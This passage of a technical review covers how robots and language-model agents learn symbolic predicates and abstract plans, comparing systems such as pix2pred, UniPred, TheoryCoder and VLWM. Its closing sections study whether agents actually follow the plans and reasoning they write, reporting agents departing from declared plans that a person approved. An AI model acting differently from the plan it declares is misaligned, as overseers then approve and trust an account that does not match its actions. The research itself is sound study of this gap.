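Here n is the number of steps in the abstract plan, n\* is the number in the demonstration, and ε is 0.00001. The demonstrations are close to the shortest possible, so a much shorter abstract plan has probably skipped something necessary. A longer one may work, but the planner would take a long time to reach it. The estimate uses only the length of each demonstration.

If the program considers one abstract plan per task, the estimated planning time is

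T = p · (N + 1,000) + (1 − p) · 100,000

where N is the number of nodes that the abstract search created, 1,000 stands for the work of refinement, and 100,000 is the penalty for failure. The units are arbitrary. On the key-and-door grid, where the demonstration has three abstract steps, the scores would be:

| Predicates | Shortest abstract plan | p | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| at goal | go-to-goal | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100,000 |
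| at goal, door open | open-door, go-to-goal | 10⁻⁵ | 99,999 |
| at goal, door open, key held | get-key, open-door, go-to-goal | 0.99999 | about 1,000 |

The program searches by hill climbing, repeatedly adding whichever predicate lowers the score most until no addition helps. In the table, "door open" lowers the score by only 1, but it makes the large drop possible when "key held" is added. In one run on Blocks, the program first added a predicate equivalent to "holding", which removed plans that stacked blocks without picking them up. It then added "nothing above", so that the planner would clear a block before lifting it, and finally "hand empty", so that the robot would not try to hold two blocks at once.

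### Results in four environments

Silver and colleagues tested the method in the four simulated environments from the previous section, with the same ten-second limit and 50 new tasks in each of ten runs. In PickPlace1D, a robot moves blocks onto targets along a line. In Painting, it washes, dries and paints objects before putting them in a box or on a shelf. The other two are Blocks and Tools, the tool-using environment. In all but PickPlace1D, the test tasks had more objects than the demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the baselines in the last six rows.

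| Method | PickPlace1D | Blocks | Painting | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates chosen by estimated planning time | 98.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Hand-written predicates | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Goal predicates only | 39.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Predicates chosen to predict the next abstract state | 98.4 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| Predicates chosen to leave few applicable actions | 98.4 | 98.4 | 20.2 | 75.8 |
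| Predicates that make the demonstrator look most rational | 98.4 | 64.8 | 88.6 | 64.2 |
| Imitating network with a simulator | 100.0 | 27.8 | 59.2 | 25.6 |
| Imitating network alone | 15.2 | 35.4 | 0.6 | 22.0 |
| Random actions | 19.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The table has no row for planning directly on raw states, which Silver and colleagues considered "highly infeasible" and did not run. The closest tests are the planner with only goal predicates and the network that tried out actions in the simulator, though that network also received the abstract state as input. The networks also improved when given about ten times as much data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of predicates matters, but weaker evidence about how well an agent could do without any.

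The method that chose predicates to predict the next abstract state did surprisingly badly, given how common its objective is in earlier research. It picked good predicates but stopped adding them too soon. In Blocks, "holding" and the goal predicates were enough to predict every demonstrated step. "Hand empty" and "clear" added nothing to the predictions, but without them the planner wasted time on plans that couldn't work.

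The learned predicates were about as good as the hand-written ones, and in PickPlace1D they made planning 7.5 times faster. Two of them meant "this block is not on any target" and "this target is clear". The first stopped the planner from moving blocks that were already in place, and the second stopped it from leaving a block on a target that another block needed.

The best vocabulary also depends on the planner. In another test on Blocks, the researchers replaced the planner's estimate of the remaining work with one called hAdd, which tends to overestimate. The search created about 122 nodes per task with predicates learned for hAdd, compared to 3,883 with the hand-written predicates. The researchers then rewrote a standard 36-block puzzle in the learned vocabulary, and a planner solved it in 12.5 seconds. The planner had found no plan after two hours with the usual vocabulary. People rarely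 combine hAdd with this type of search, so the result doesn't show that the standard predicates are poor in general.

Learning took 2.8 hours for Blocks and 5.2 hours for Tools, compared with less than three minutes when people supplied the predicates. The demonstrations came from a planner that used the hand-written predicates, so someone had already chosen suitable predicates before the data was produced. A person could give the demonstrations instead, so the method doesn't require hand-written predicates.

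### Reading numbered predicates

The program labels its predicates P1, P2, P3 and so on. The researchers added names such as "holding" and "hand empty" afterwards, when they read the expressions and judged what they meant. The lists were short enough to read, averaging 6 predicates in Blocks and 27 in Tools, including the goal predicates.

In one Blocks run, the predicate that served as "holding" was true when a block's height coordinate was above 0.875, although the robot's data included a feature that directly recorded whether it was grasping the block. The height test worked because the robot lifts blocks higher than it stacks them. But the top block of a tall enough tower would also count as held, even if the robot wasn't touching it. A person who read "holding" on a display would have no reason to expect this mistake.

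Other expressions are harder to name. In a Painting run, washing, drying and painting an object all required its y-coordinate to be at most −0.306. That condition is precise and easy to check, but most people would need to see the room to know what it was for. In a Tools run, the operator for picking up a screwdriver required that no screw was fastened yet. That condition is easy to understand, but the environment's physical rules don't require it. It probably held whenever the demonstrator picked up a screwdriver, and the method for learning preconditions keeps any fact that always held.

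### pix2pred: predicates from a vision-language model

The grammar needs a list of numerical features for every object, and it can't express something like "this patty looks cooked" unless one of those features captures it. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes pix2pred, which gets candidate predicates from a vision-language model and applies them directly to camera images. The system needs 3 to 12 demonstrations, recorded as images before and after each skill, with the skills' names and short descriptions of the objects. As before, it also needs predicates for the goals.

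The vision-language model proposes candidates by looking at one demonstration at a time and listing facts that might matter, such as cooked(patty1). The prompt asks for synonyms and antonyms, so the list may also include "grilled" and "uncooked". A program discards facts about objects that don't exist, replaces the remaining objects with variables, and removes duplicates. In most of the test domains, this produced more than 100 predicates. The prompts for the robot tests capped the proposals at 25 facts per demonstration, because the model sometimes proposed over a thousand.

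The same model then labels every proposed fact as true, false or unknown in each image, and the system counts "unknown" as false. From the second image on, the prompt also includes the previous image, the previous labels and the name of the skill the demonstrator just used. The model must describe what changed before it gives its new labels. During training, the system also prompts it to check its answers. Athalye and colleagues found that such explanations made the labels much more accurate.

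The program selects concepts using Silver and colleagues' hill climbing and planning-time estimate, with allowances for wrong labels. In the simulated tests, a fact became a precondition if it held before at least 80% of the relevant steps, rather than all of them, and the program deleted operators that covered less than 5% of a skill's uses. When several candidates mean nearly the same thing, the program tends to choose the one the model labelled most consistently. It picked "cooked" from a group that included "raw", "uncook" and "grilling".

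To solve a new task, the vision-language model labels the starting image, a classical planner finds a plan, and the robot carries it out. The system does not search over refinements in a simulator, although the robot replanned after each step in some real-world runs.

The simulated tests covered five sets of tasks: boiling water, filling cups with coffee, and three kinds of burger-making. The main competitor was ViLa, a method in which a vision-language model plans directly from images, and one version also received the demonstrations. pix2pred had the highest success rate on four of the five sets. On the fifth, a two-step kitchen task, ViLa with demonstrations did about as well. It did much worse on burgers, which took 15 steps or more. In about half of the burger tests, the robot started with something in its hand, which never happened in the demonstrations. ViLa tried to pick up another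 object without putting down the first. pix2pred had invented a predicate for an empty hand, so its planner put the object down.

Selecting among the proposed predicates was essential. The system failed completely when the researchers kept all of them. When the vision-language model made the selection, it chose redundant predicates, such as "raw" alongside "cooked", and the system succeeded less often.

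Athalye and colleagues also tested pix2pred on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. A person wearing a camera gave 6 demonstrations of clearing and wiping a table and 10 of using a juicer. The test tasks then changed something, with three starting positions for each change:

| Change | Cleanup: pix2pred | Cleanup: ViLa | Juice: pix2pred | Juice: ViLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 |
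| New room | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| More objects | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| First new goal | 3/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 |
| Second new goal | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |

pix2pred produced a correct plan in 25 of 30 cases and ViLa in 16. These figures count correct plans rather than completed jobs, and three trials per cell are too few to compare individual rows. The second cleanup goal shows the kind of recombination that the researchers were after. The eraser was in a narrow bin, so the robot had to tip out the bin, pick up the eraser, wipe the table and put the eraser back. No demonstration contained that sequence.

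All of pix2pred's failures in the robot tests came from the vision-language model giving a predicate the wrong truth value. The robot tests used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the simulations used GPT-4o. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors.

### Learning what a predicate means from its effects

A detector trained on the robot's own data may be more reliable than a general-purpose model that has never seen the scene. Training normally requires labels, but a predicate that a program has just invented has none. Li and colleagues' system, IVNTR, addresses this by guessing which skills change the predicate.

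On the grid, each guess has one entry for each of the three skills: +1 if the skill makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it does not change it. The guess (+1, 0, 0) fits "key held". With this guess, the network can learn to output "false" before get-key, "true" after it, and the same answer before and after each of the other two skills. The guess (+1, +1, 0) requires "true" after get-key and "false" before open-door. But the state after get-key is also the state before open-door, so no network can give both answers, and the error stays high. IVNTR uses the error to decide what to guess next. It then selects among the successful predicates by how useful they are for planning.

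With three skills there are only 27 possible guesses, but with ten there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, for each combination of object types. IVNTR avoids trying them all but still takes hours. In six simulated robot domains, it solved an average of 77% of new tasks, while most existing methods solved less than 35%.

UniPred (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*) uses a language model to guess a set of predicates and their effects by filling in the missing parts of a PDDL description of the task. A network then trains on each guess, and the language model receives the network's error as a score from 0 to 100 to help it improve the next guess. For camera images, the networks use features from DINOv3, a large pre-trained vision model, and about 20 demonstrations are enough.

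IVNTR is the natural comparison for learning from data alone. The table gives success on new tasks and total learning time in the three simulated domains where both systems worked.

| Domain | UniPred: success | IVNTR: success | UniPred: time | IVNTR: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95.2% | 94.0% | 20 min | 85 min |
| Blocks | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68 min | 216 min |
| Tools | 100% | 100% | 196 min | 753 min |

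The language model mainly saves time. A single proposal from it, without feedback or revision, led to 25.0% success on new tasks across four domains, compared with 94.2% for the full system.

In the other two simulated domains, packing boxes and cleaning a table, UniPred scored 100% and 93.4% while IVNTR scored zero. The gap comes mainly from how UniPred handles facts like "no toys on the table" and has little to do with the language model. The robot may wipe the table only when that fact is true, but removing a toy makes it true only if the toy was the last one, so no operator can list it as a regular effect. UniPred instead computes it after each step from the positions of the individual toys. When Wang and colleagues added this feature to IVNTR, its score for table cleaning rose from zero to 91.6%.

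They also compared methods for planning from real photographs, again on new tasks:

| Method | Table cleaning | Retrieving objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| IVNTR with computed facts | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| pix2pred, given correct predicates and some correct labels | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| pix2pred, given correct predicates | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| ViLa with hand-written constraints | 11.3% | 30.0% |

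pix2pred has no score of its own here because it failed to propose "hand empty" and its labels were too inconsistent to learn operators from. In Athalye and colleagues' burger tests, it had invented that very predicate, and in their robot tests they supplied it. The comparison favours UniPred in one respect, since its detectors trained on scenes like the test scenes while pix2pred relied on GPT-4o's general knowledge. It does suggest that wrong labels are a bigger problem than missing predicates in clutter, because pix2pred improved so much when it received some correct labels.

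Wang and colleagues tested UniPred on a real robot arm, giving full credit for success on the first attempt, half for the second and a third for the third. UniPred averaged 0.78 for table cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval. A person choosing the skills, with the same cameras and controls, averaged 0.87 and 0.95. Most of UniPred's remaining failures came from detector errors in unfamiliar situations.

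### Names and what they refer to

A detector prompted with a predicate's name may respond to something other than what the name describes. This limits the apparent advantage that the English names produced by vision-language models and language models have over P1 and P2. For the juicer, the robot had to judge whether a cup was under a valve. Athalye and colleagues tried the names "UnderWasteValve", "ReadyToReceiveWaste" and "WithinWasteRegion", but the model's answers were unreliable with all three, so they marked the regions on the table. People would have understood any of these names, so better wording could not have solved the problem.

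The same concept can also appear under different names. In three burger experiments, pix2pred needed to represent an empty hand. It used "empty\_hands0" in one run and a numerical comparison, "the robot's fingers are at 0.5 or less", in another. In the third, it used "clear5(robot)", which became false when the robot picked something up and true when the robot put it down. Someone reading the third plan might think "clear" meant that nothing was in the robot's way. The planner would work equally well with any of the three because it uses only the preconditions and effects, not the name.

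Wang and colleagues tested more directly what names contribute by removing the names of the skills and known predicates from the language model's prompt, leaving only the object types and a minimal description of the task. Average success on new tasks barely changed, from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning took more than three times as long. Names help the language model guess which predicates are worth training, while what each detector responds to depends on the guessed effects and the demonstrations.

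Knowing how each skill changes a predicate doesn't settle what the predicate means either. Suppose that, on the grid, get-key makes a predicate true and no other skill changes it. The predicate could mean "the agent has the key" or "the key is not on the floor", since both are true at the same times in every demonstration. If somebody else takes the key, only the second is true, and an agent whose detector had learned that meaning would go straight to the door without the key. A few staged scenes in which the two meanings disagree would reveal the problem, while more demonstrations of the same kind would not.

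Correct labels can still lead to a wrong rule. In the juicer experiment, pix2pred's operator for putting a cup under the waste valve required the cup to be plastic. The cup may well have been plastic, but a robot with only a glass one would find no plan. Demonstrations that contain only successes can't rule out such a condition, because they never show what happens without it. Liang and colleagues introduced VisualPredicator in 2024. It also uses a vision-language model to invent predicates, but its agent tries skills and compares the attempts that work with those that fail. A single success with a glass cup would remove the condition. ExoPredicator, a 2025 system from the same line of research, also models changes that continue without the agent, such as water heating up, which ordinary operators leave out.

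The most reliable check on a named predicate is to compare its outputs with a person's judgments in new scenes. Wang and colleagues did this for "in box" and "hand empty", using 100 photographs of unfamiliar objects and backgrounds for each predicate. The original detectors performed poorly, especially on "hand empty". Retraining them on altered copies of the demonstration images raised accuracy to 97% for "in box" and 88% for "hand empty". If errors were independent, a robot that checked "hand empty" ten times during a plan in such a scene would get all ten right only 28% of the time.

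## Language models that write the rules and the plans

In pix2pred and UniPred, a language model suggested predicates, while other programs chose among them and did the planning. Language models can also do more of the work, in three main ways. Some write a formal domain of predicates and operators for a classical planner to search. Others write a program that simulates the world, so that a search algorithm can try out actions in it. Still others write the plan itself in ordinary sentences. People can read all three kinds of output. A computer can work out exactly what follows from a formal domain or a program, but errors in ordinary sentences are much harder to detect automatically.

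Banihashemi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a detailed PDDL domain and a purpose in plain English, and asked it for a simpler domain that serves the purpose. For example, the actions for entering a username and a password might become a single login action. Planning software and human experts checked the results. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more when it had to merge alternative actions, and more still when it had to merge sequences of actions. It was also better at simplifying actions than at simplifying the facts that those actions change. The researchers did not ask GPT-4o how each abstract action maps onto detailed ones, so the tests don't show whether plans in the new domains can be refined into detailed ones.

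### A program that simulates the game

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, combined a formal domain with a simulation program. Their system, TheoryCoder, plays puzzle games on a grid. People write the predicates and operators, along with a short function that checks whether each predicate is true in a raw state. GPT-4o writes the simulation, a Python program that takes a raw state and a move and outputs the next raw state. The system works as follows:

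1. The agent makes up to ten random moves. GPT-4o receives a record of them, the list of possible moves and a description of the game, and writes a first version of the program.
2. Fast Downward, a classical planner, finds an abstract plan.
3. For each operator in the plan, a breadth-first search tries out moves in the program until it reaches a state in which the operator's effects are true.
4. The agent plays these moves in the real game. If it doesn't win, GPT-4o receives the predicted states and the actual ones, labelled with the operator that the agent was carrying out, and corrects the program.
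5. If the comparison doesn't reveal the error, the agent tries other operators whose preconditions hold at the start, which gives GPT-4o more evidence.

On the key-and-door grid, the search for get-key would stop at the first simulated state in which "key held" is true.

The hardest test game was Baba Is You, in which the player changes the rules by pushing words together. Forming "rock is flag" turns every rock into a flag. GPT-4o's program did not include this effect at first, but the list of errors included the label of the rule the agent had just formed, and GPT-4o added the missing code. Another level took four corrections. Pushing a rock into a substance called goop makes both disappear, but GPT-4o first wrote code that removed only the rock, and one of its later changes was irrelevant.

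TheoryCoder treats a failed search as a sign that the program is wrong. In the layout with the crate, the fault is in the abstract plan, but the published algorithm would collect more evidence about the program and then return to the same plan.

### Results with and without the abstract plan

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues compared TheoryCoder with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, which wrote out the moves directly. o1 had six attempts at each level and saw the results of its earlier attempts. TheoryCoder solved all 39 levels across four games, while o1 failed 17. TheoryCoder made 11 calls to a language model, and o1 made 132. These counts understate TheoryCoder's computation because they exclude its searches, which run on an ordinary computer.

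In Baba Is You, the researchers also gave o1 the true rules and an abstract plan that would win. It still failed four of the 13 levels, compared with five without this help. Its main difficulty was therefore turning a plan into moves, which TheoryCoder leaves to a search. Models have improved a lot since o1, so its failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

Another test measures the value of concepts more directly. The researchers kept the simulation program and the search but removed the abstract plan, so a single search had to reach the final goal. The table gives planning times in seconds, with a limit of 500. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes into holes. In Push Boulders, the player crosses a maze by pushing boxes into patches of poison.

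| Level | With the abstract plan | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban 1 | 24.58 | no plan found |
| Sokoban 2 | 0.40 | 149.70 |
| Sokoban 3 | 0.13 | 2.61 |
| Sokoban 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Sokoban 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Push Boulders 2 | 30.11 | 432.58 |
| Push Boulders 3 | 434.89 | no plan found |
| Push Boulders 4 | 8.14 | 59.73 |

The abstract plan helps because it divides one deep search into several shallow ones. If each move doubled the number of new states, a search 30 moves deep would examine about two billion states, while three searches of ten moves each would examine about 6,000 in all. The gain was small on easy levels, and the researchers found no significant difference in the other two games, which have small grids.

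The gain also depends on well-chosen concepts. The only operator for Sokoban pushes one box into a hole. With only that effect, it would let the agent store one box while pushing another into a corner, where that box would stay stuck. The researchers used their understanding of Sokoban to add "no box is stuck" to the operator's effects, which makes the search reject any route that strands a box.

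Once GPT-4o has written a good program, the agent can reuse it. A program written for one version of Baba Is You solved all 40 levels of another version without changes, although the two versions look different.

### Writing the concepts as well

In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) removed most of the hand-written part. Their system, TheoryCoder-2, uses GPT-4o to write the PDDL domain, the start and goal of each level, and the functions that check the predicates, as well as the simulation program.

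The prompt describes the game and gives a few toy examples from outside it. In one, the operator "eat" can be applied only if the agent has not eaten the apple, and afterwards the agent has eaten it. The prompt also asks for files that are as minimal as possible and forbids predicates that imply relations such as "from" or "to". These instructions matter because, according to the researchers, language models struggle to choose a suitable level of detail on their own. People therefore still influence how coarse the concepts are, even though they no longer choose them.

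TheoryCoder-2 plays the games in a planned order and keeps what it has written. In a simple maze game called Labyrinth, GPT-4o wrote an operator for moving onto an object, which the agent then reused in two other games. In BabyAI, a grid world with keys and coloured doors, the agent learned to pick up a key on one level and to unlock a door on another. Three later levels, each with several rooms, required both skills. When the old operators are enough, GPT-4o only writes the new starting state and goal.

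The agent tests the simulation program as before, by playing and comparing predictions with results. The functions that check the predicates were more fragile. When doors were labeled "open\_door" or "closed\_door" in the game's data, GPT-4o wrote functions that would work only if, for example, an open door vanished from the data. The errors stopped when the researchers changed the data to represent each door as one object, marked as closed or not and locked or not.

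A program can also contain an error that has no effect in the levels it has been run on. The published program for BabyAI stops the agent at walls and shut doors but lets it walk through keys, although according to the game's description the agent cannot share a cell with any object. A programmer can find such a mistake by reading the code, which is impossible with a world model made of latent vectors.

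### What reuse saves

The comparison measured how many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, each method used on 13 levels. The competitors were o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model that wrote out the moves directly; LLM+P, in which a language model writes a new PDDL domain for each level; and WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a simulation program but no abstract domain. The table shows the token counts for some of the levels and the total.

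| Task | TheoryCoder-2 | TheoryCoder-2 without reuse | o4-mini | LLM+P | WorldCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 21,378 | 21,378 | 5,173 | 28,931 | 56,360 |
| BabyAI, unlocking | 33,116 | 33,116 | 5,705 | 50,071 | 97,938 |
| BabyAI, first combined level | 1,961 | 44,725 | 40,960 | 41,515 | 119,330 |
| BabyAI, third combined level | 2,454 | 45,017 | 29,791 | 55,078 | 120,375 |
| MiniHack, 15 × 15 | 0 | 4,837 | 1,402 | 12,124 | 0 |
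| All 13 levels | 121,529 | 268,241 | 157,206 | 443,307 | 437,719 |

TheoryCoder-2 used more tokens than o4-mini on the early levels but saved enough on later levels to offset this. It solved both of the combined levels shown, and none of the three competitors did.

Without reuse, TheoryCoder-2 used more tokens than o4-mini overall, so its savings come from reusing earlier work. It reuses both the simulation program and the concepts, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. WorldCoder also used no tokens on the MiniHack level, simply because its old program still worked. The timing test with the first TheoryCoder is therefore better evidence that the concepts themselves help.

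In another variant, a language model wrote the abstractions and the plan in words, without PDDL or a simulation program. This variant used 267,180 tokens. The researchers noticed that its abstract plans often included unnecessary low-level detail. An abstract plan in PDDL can contain only the operators in the domain.

Both systems need a text list of objects and their coordinates, and they have worked only in deterministic grid games.

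### Planning in sentences

Few everyday activities come with such a list. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Meta that plans household tasks from video. The Vision Language World Model, or VLWM, receives a video of what has happened so far and a goal such as "cook tomato and eggs". It describes the present situation and what the finished result should be like, then writes a plan in which each action is followed by the change it should cause. After "Preheat the skillet on the stove", for instance, it might write that the skillet goes from cold to hot and is ready for cooking.

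These sentences serve as operators, but there is no defined list of predicates, and no detector checks whether "ready for cooking" is true. The model learned the format from about 2.2 million examples. Roughly half came from written chains of reasoning, and the rest came from 180,000 mostly instructional videos. Other models captioned the videos, and a large language model condensed the captions into goals, actions and changes, then revised its drafts twice.

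VLWM can write one plan from start to finish, or it can search. When it searches, it writes several candidate plans with their predicted changes, and a smaller language model called the critic scores each one. The system chooses the plan with the lowest score.

Nobody labelled plans as good or bad to train the critic. The researchers made pairs automatically, on the principle that a partial plan should cost less after a sensible next step and more after a step from an unrelated task. A plan should also cost less than the same plan with its steps shuffled. If C₊ is the cost of the better plan in a pair and C₋ the cost of the worse one, the main part of the loss is

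L = max(0, 1 + C₊ − C₋)²

The loss is zero when the worse plan's cost is at least 1 higher than the better plan's. If the better plan has a cost of 0.2 and the worse one 0.7, the gap is 0.5 too small and the loss is 0.25.

The researchers tested the critic by adding irrelevant steps to the end of complete plans and checking whether it gave its best score at the point where the real plan ended. It did so in 96.9% of cases. Without the sentences about changes, accuracy fell to 88.1%, and on first-person kitchen videos, which were unlike the training data, it fell from 90.1% to 64.0%. This is good evidence that describing the intermediate states helps the search as well as the reader. However, steps from an unrelated task are easy to spot. A critic trained this way might detect an omelette recipe in a plan for opening a door, and perhaps a door opened before the agent has the key, but there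 is no particular reason to expect it to detect a crate in the way.

### Benchmarks and human judgments

Visual Planning for Assistance is a benchmark in which a system predicts the next three or four steps of an activity in a video. VLWM did better than earlier systems on eight of its 12 measures. When predicting three steps, it got the whole sequence right 27.9% of the time on a set of 180 tasks, compared with 21.8% for the best earlier system, and 13.5% of the time on a set of 18 tasks, compared with 12.0%. These figures are low partly because only the recorded sequence counts as correct, even if another would work. RoboVQA is a set of questions about robot tasks, scored by how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. VLWM scored 74.2 on it, and RoboBrain, a model specialised for robots, scored 72.1. On the WorldPrediction test, the critic had to pick the correctly ordered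 plan from four options. It was right 45.4% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

The researchers also asked five people to choose between pairs of plans, in 550 comparisons. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players:

| Source of the plan | Elo score |
|---|---|
| VLWM, lowest-cost candidate | 1261 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1099 |
| VLWM, highest-cost candidate | 992 |
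| Qwen2.5-VL | 974 |
| Plan recorded in the dataset | 952 |
| PerceptionLM | 721 |

VLWM's 162-point lead over Llama 4 Maverick means people can be expected to prefer its plan about 72% of the time. The recorded plans did badly, which suggests that benchmarks based on them are unreliable.

The paper's abstract reports that search improves the Elo score by 27% over VLWM's direct mode. But the text describes the lower-scoring version, at 992, as selecting the plan to which the critic assigns the highest cost. The comparison is therefore between the plans the critic rates best and worst, which should exaggerate the benefit of search. The percentage also means little because the Elo scale's starting value of 1000 is arbitrary. The experiment does show that people tend to agree with the critic, although they only read the plans and did not cook from them.

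### Named actions, unnamed states

A system can also describe its actions in words while representing its states as latent vectors. *Learning Planning Abstractions from Language* (2024) describes PARL, in which a language model turns instructions into named actions such as "pick up the blue pan from the sink". Neural networks learn to predict the latent state after each action and whether the action is feasible. A tree search then looks for a sequence that ends with the requested action, and rates each sequence by its least feasible step.

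In BabyAI, PARL was trained on tasks that took at most three abstract actions and tested on tasks that took at least five. When a hand-written program carried out each action, PARL solved 87% to 94% of the test tasks in three settings, while a reinforcement-learning agent that chose among the same actions solved 0% to 44%. When PARL used learned low-level control instead, its success rate fell to 39% to 52%.

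In a simulated kitchen, PARL learned to remove a large pan from the sink before putting a mug in. People can read that plan, but PARL chose the first step because of a feasibility score computed from a vector, so there is no statement such as "the sink is full" for them to check.

### Testing written plans against hidden rules

Plans in ordinary language can sound right and still break the rules of the task. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers wrote 50 tasks in PDDL but gave the language models only English descriptions. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages, assigning patients to hospital beds and distributing work among servers, and ten had no solution. A program checked every action against the hidden PDDL rules, so a plan could not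 pass by reaching the goal through an impossible step.

The tests covered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. In 1,200 episodes, the model wrote a complete plan in advance, using one of six prompting methods. In another 600, it acted step by step through tools and could inspect the current state at any time, but an action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the episode.

GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step first did best, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%). Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. These plans accounted for 89% of the failures. A method that searches over partial plans used about 22 times as many tokens as a simple prompt and did worse with three of the four models.

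When agents acted step by step, the best success rate was only 40%, and impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks. Acting this way should have been at least as easy as planning in advance, because an agent can get the full task description with four tool calls, write a complete plan and then carry it out. Agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a second copy of the model to review each action hardly changed the number of impossible actions, and many more episodes ran out of time. The reviewer read the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state.

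The models correctly identified a task as impossible in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%) and wrongly identified a solvable task as impossible in one of 1,440. A classical planner can prove that a small problem has no solution by examining every reachable abstract state.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. The error rates therefore don't describe current systems, but anyone can run the same checks on a newer model. The rule that one impossible action ends the episode is strict. It suits tasks involving hospital beds better than those on a web page, where an impossible action may only produce an error message. The researchers also suggest using such a checker during the task to block impossible actions before the agent takes them, but they did not test whether agents would then recover.

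### Whether the system follows its written plan

Even a plan that passes every check explains an agent's behaviour only if the agent follows it. TheoryCoder has to follow its plan, because each low-level search ends only when the program predicts that the current operator's effects are true. If someone changes an operator in the plan, the agent pursues a different result. In many newer systems, a single network writes a plan in words and then produces actions, but nothing forces it to follow the plan. It might instead base its actions on the camera image or on habits from training. Researchers can test whether the network follows the plan by changing or deleting the text and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

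Two studies edited the written reasoning of the same robot model, DeepThinkVLA, with seemingly conflicting results. This vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands, and writes out its reasoning before it acts. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave it corrupted instructions, which made it fail many tasks, and then replaced its reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), correcting the model's reasoning made no significant difference to success. Removing the reasoning changed 18.6% of its actions and replacing it with gibberish changed 22.2%, but the changes did not go in the intended direction.

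The likely explanation is that the text matters most when the robot has no other source for the same information. The 47.8-point recovery came from LIBERO-Goal, a set of tasks that only language specifies, and the corrupted instruction was no help. When the instruction and image already make the task clear, the robot can largely ignore its written reasoning. The LIBERO-Goal results therefore don't show that a person could correct the robot in ordinary use by editing its reasoning.

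A robot may also try to follow its plan and fail. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions. This covers both a robot that ignores the words "pick up the cup" and one that drops the cup, although the plan misstates the robot's decision only in the first case.

Research on driving models has produced a similar dispute. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning had only a minor effect on planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route caused large drops. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that this evidence compares models trained with and without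 reasoning. A model trained without reasoning may drive just as well by other means, but that doesn't show whether a model trained with reasoning depends on what it writes. To find out, researchers have to keep the model and the scene fixed and change what the text means.

Training may strengthen the connection between a model's written reasoning and its decisions. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. They rewarded a driving model for reasoning that matched the scene and followed logically from step to step. In artificial tests with rare situations, the trained model responded to changes in the scene 1.6 times as much as a leading model did. The reward measures the connection only indirectly, because reasoning can be accurate and coherent without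 affecting the decision.

Language agents that work through text also depart from their plans, especially long ones. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared the structure of agents' declared plans with what the agents did. On one benchmark, agents kept to the structure of 36.5% to 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, but only 4.8% to 21.4% of plans with six or seven. On WebArena, where plans averaged fewer than four steps, they kept to the structure of 65.6% to 69.1%. Some of these departures may have been sensible reactions to unexpected events, but a person who approved the plan in advance would still have approved something different from what the agent did.

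The text's influence on an agent's actions also changes as the agent reasons. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model at 240 points in its reasoning on a grid task and added a sentence saying that its second choice of move was correct. The more confident the model was in its first choice, the less often the added sentence changed its move (rank correlation −0.42). The sentence also had less effect later in the reasoning. So if a person corrects the text near the end, the model may have already made its decision.

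Experiments that delete a plan need careful controls. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replays an agent's steps with and without its plan and compares the network's internal activity. According to the paper, deleting the plan also shortens the text and shifts the position of everything after it. The agent's later messages may also repeat parts of the plan, which would then remain after the deletion. Comparisons with shuffled plans and meaningless text of the same length would help separate these effects from the effect of the plan's content.

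A plan can also influence an agent that doesn't follow it faithfully. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 attempts by programming agents to fix software, using four language models and eight variations of the plan. A poor plan lowered performance more than having no plan at all. Even relevant extra steps could lower performance if they came early and didn't fit the way the model usually worked. Software that forces an agent to complete each step would make the plan a more accurate account of the agent's behaviour, but it would also stop the agent from abandoning a bad plan.

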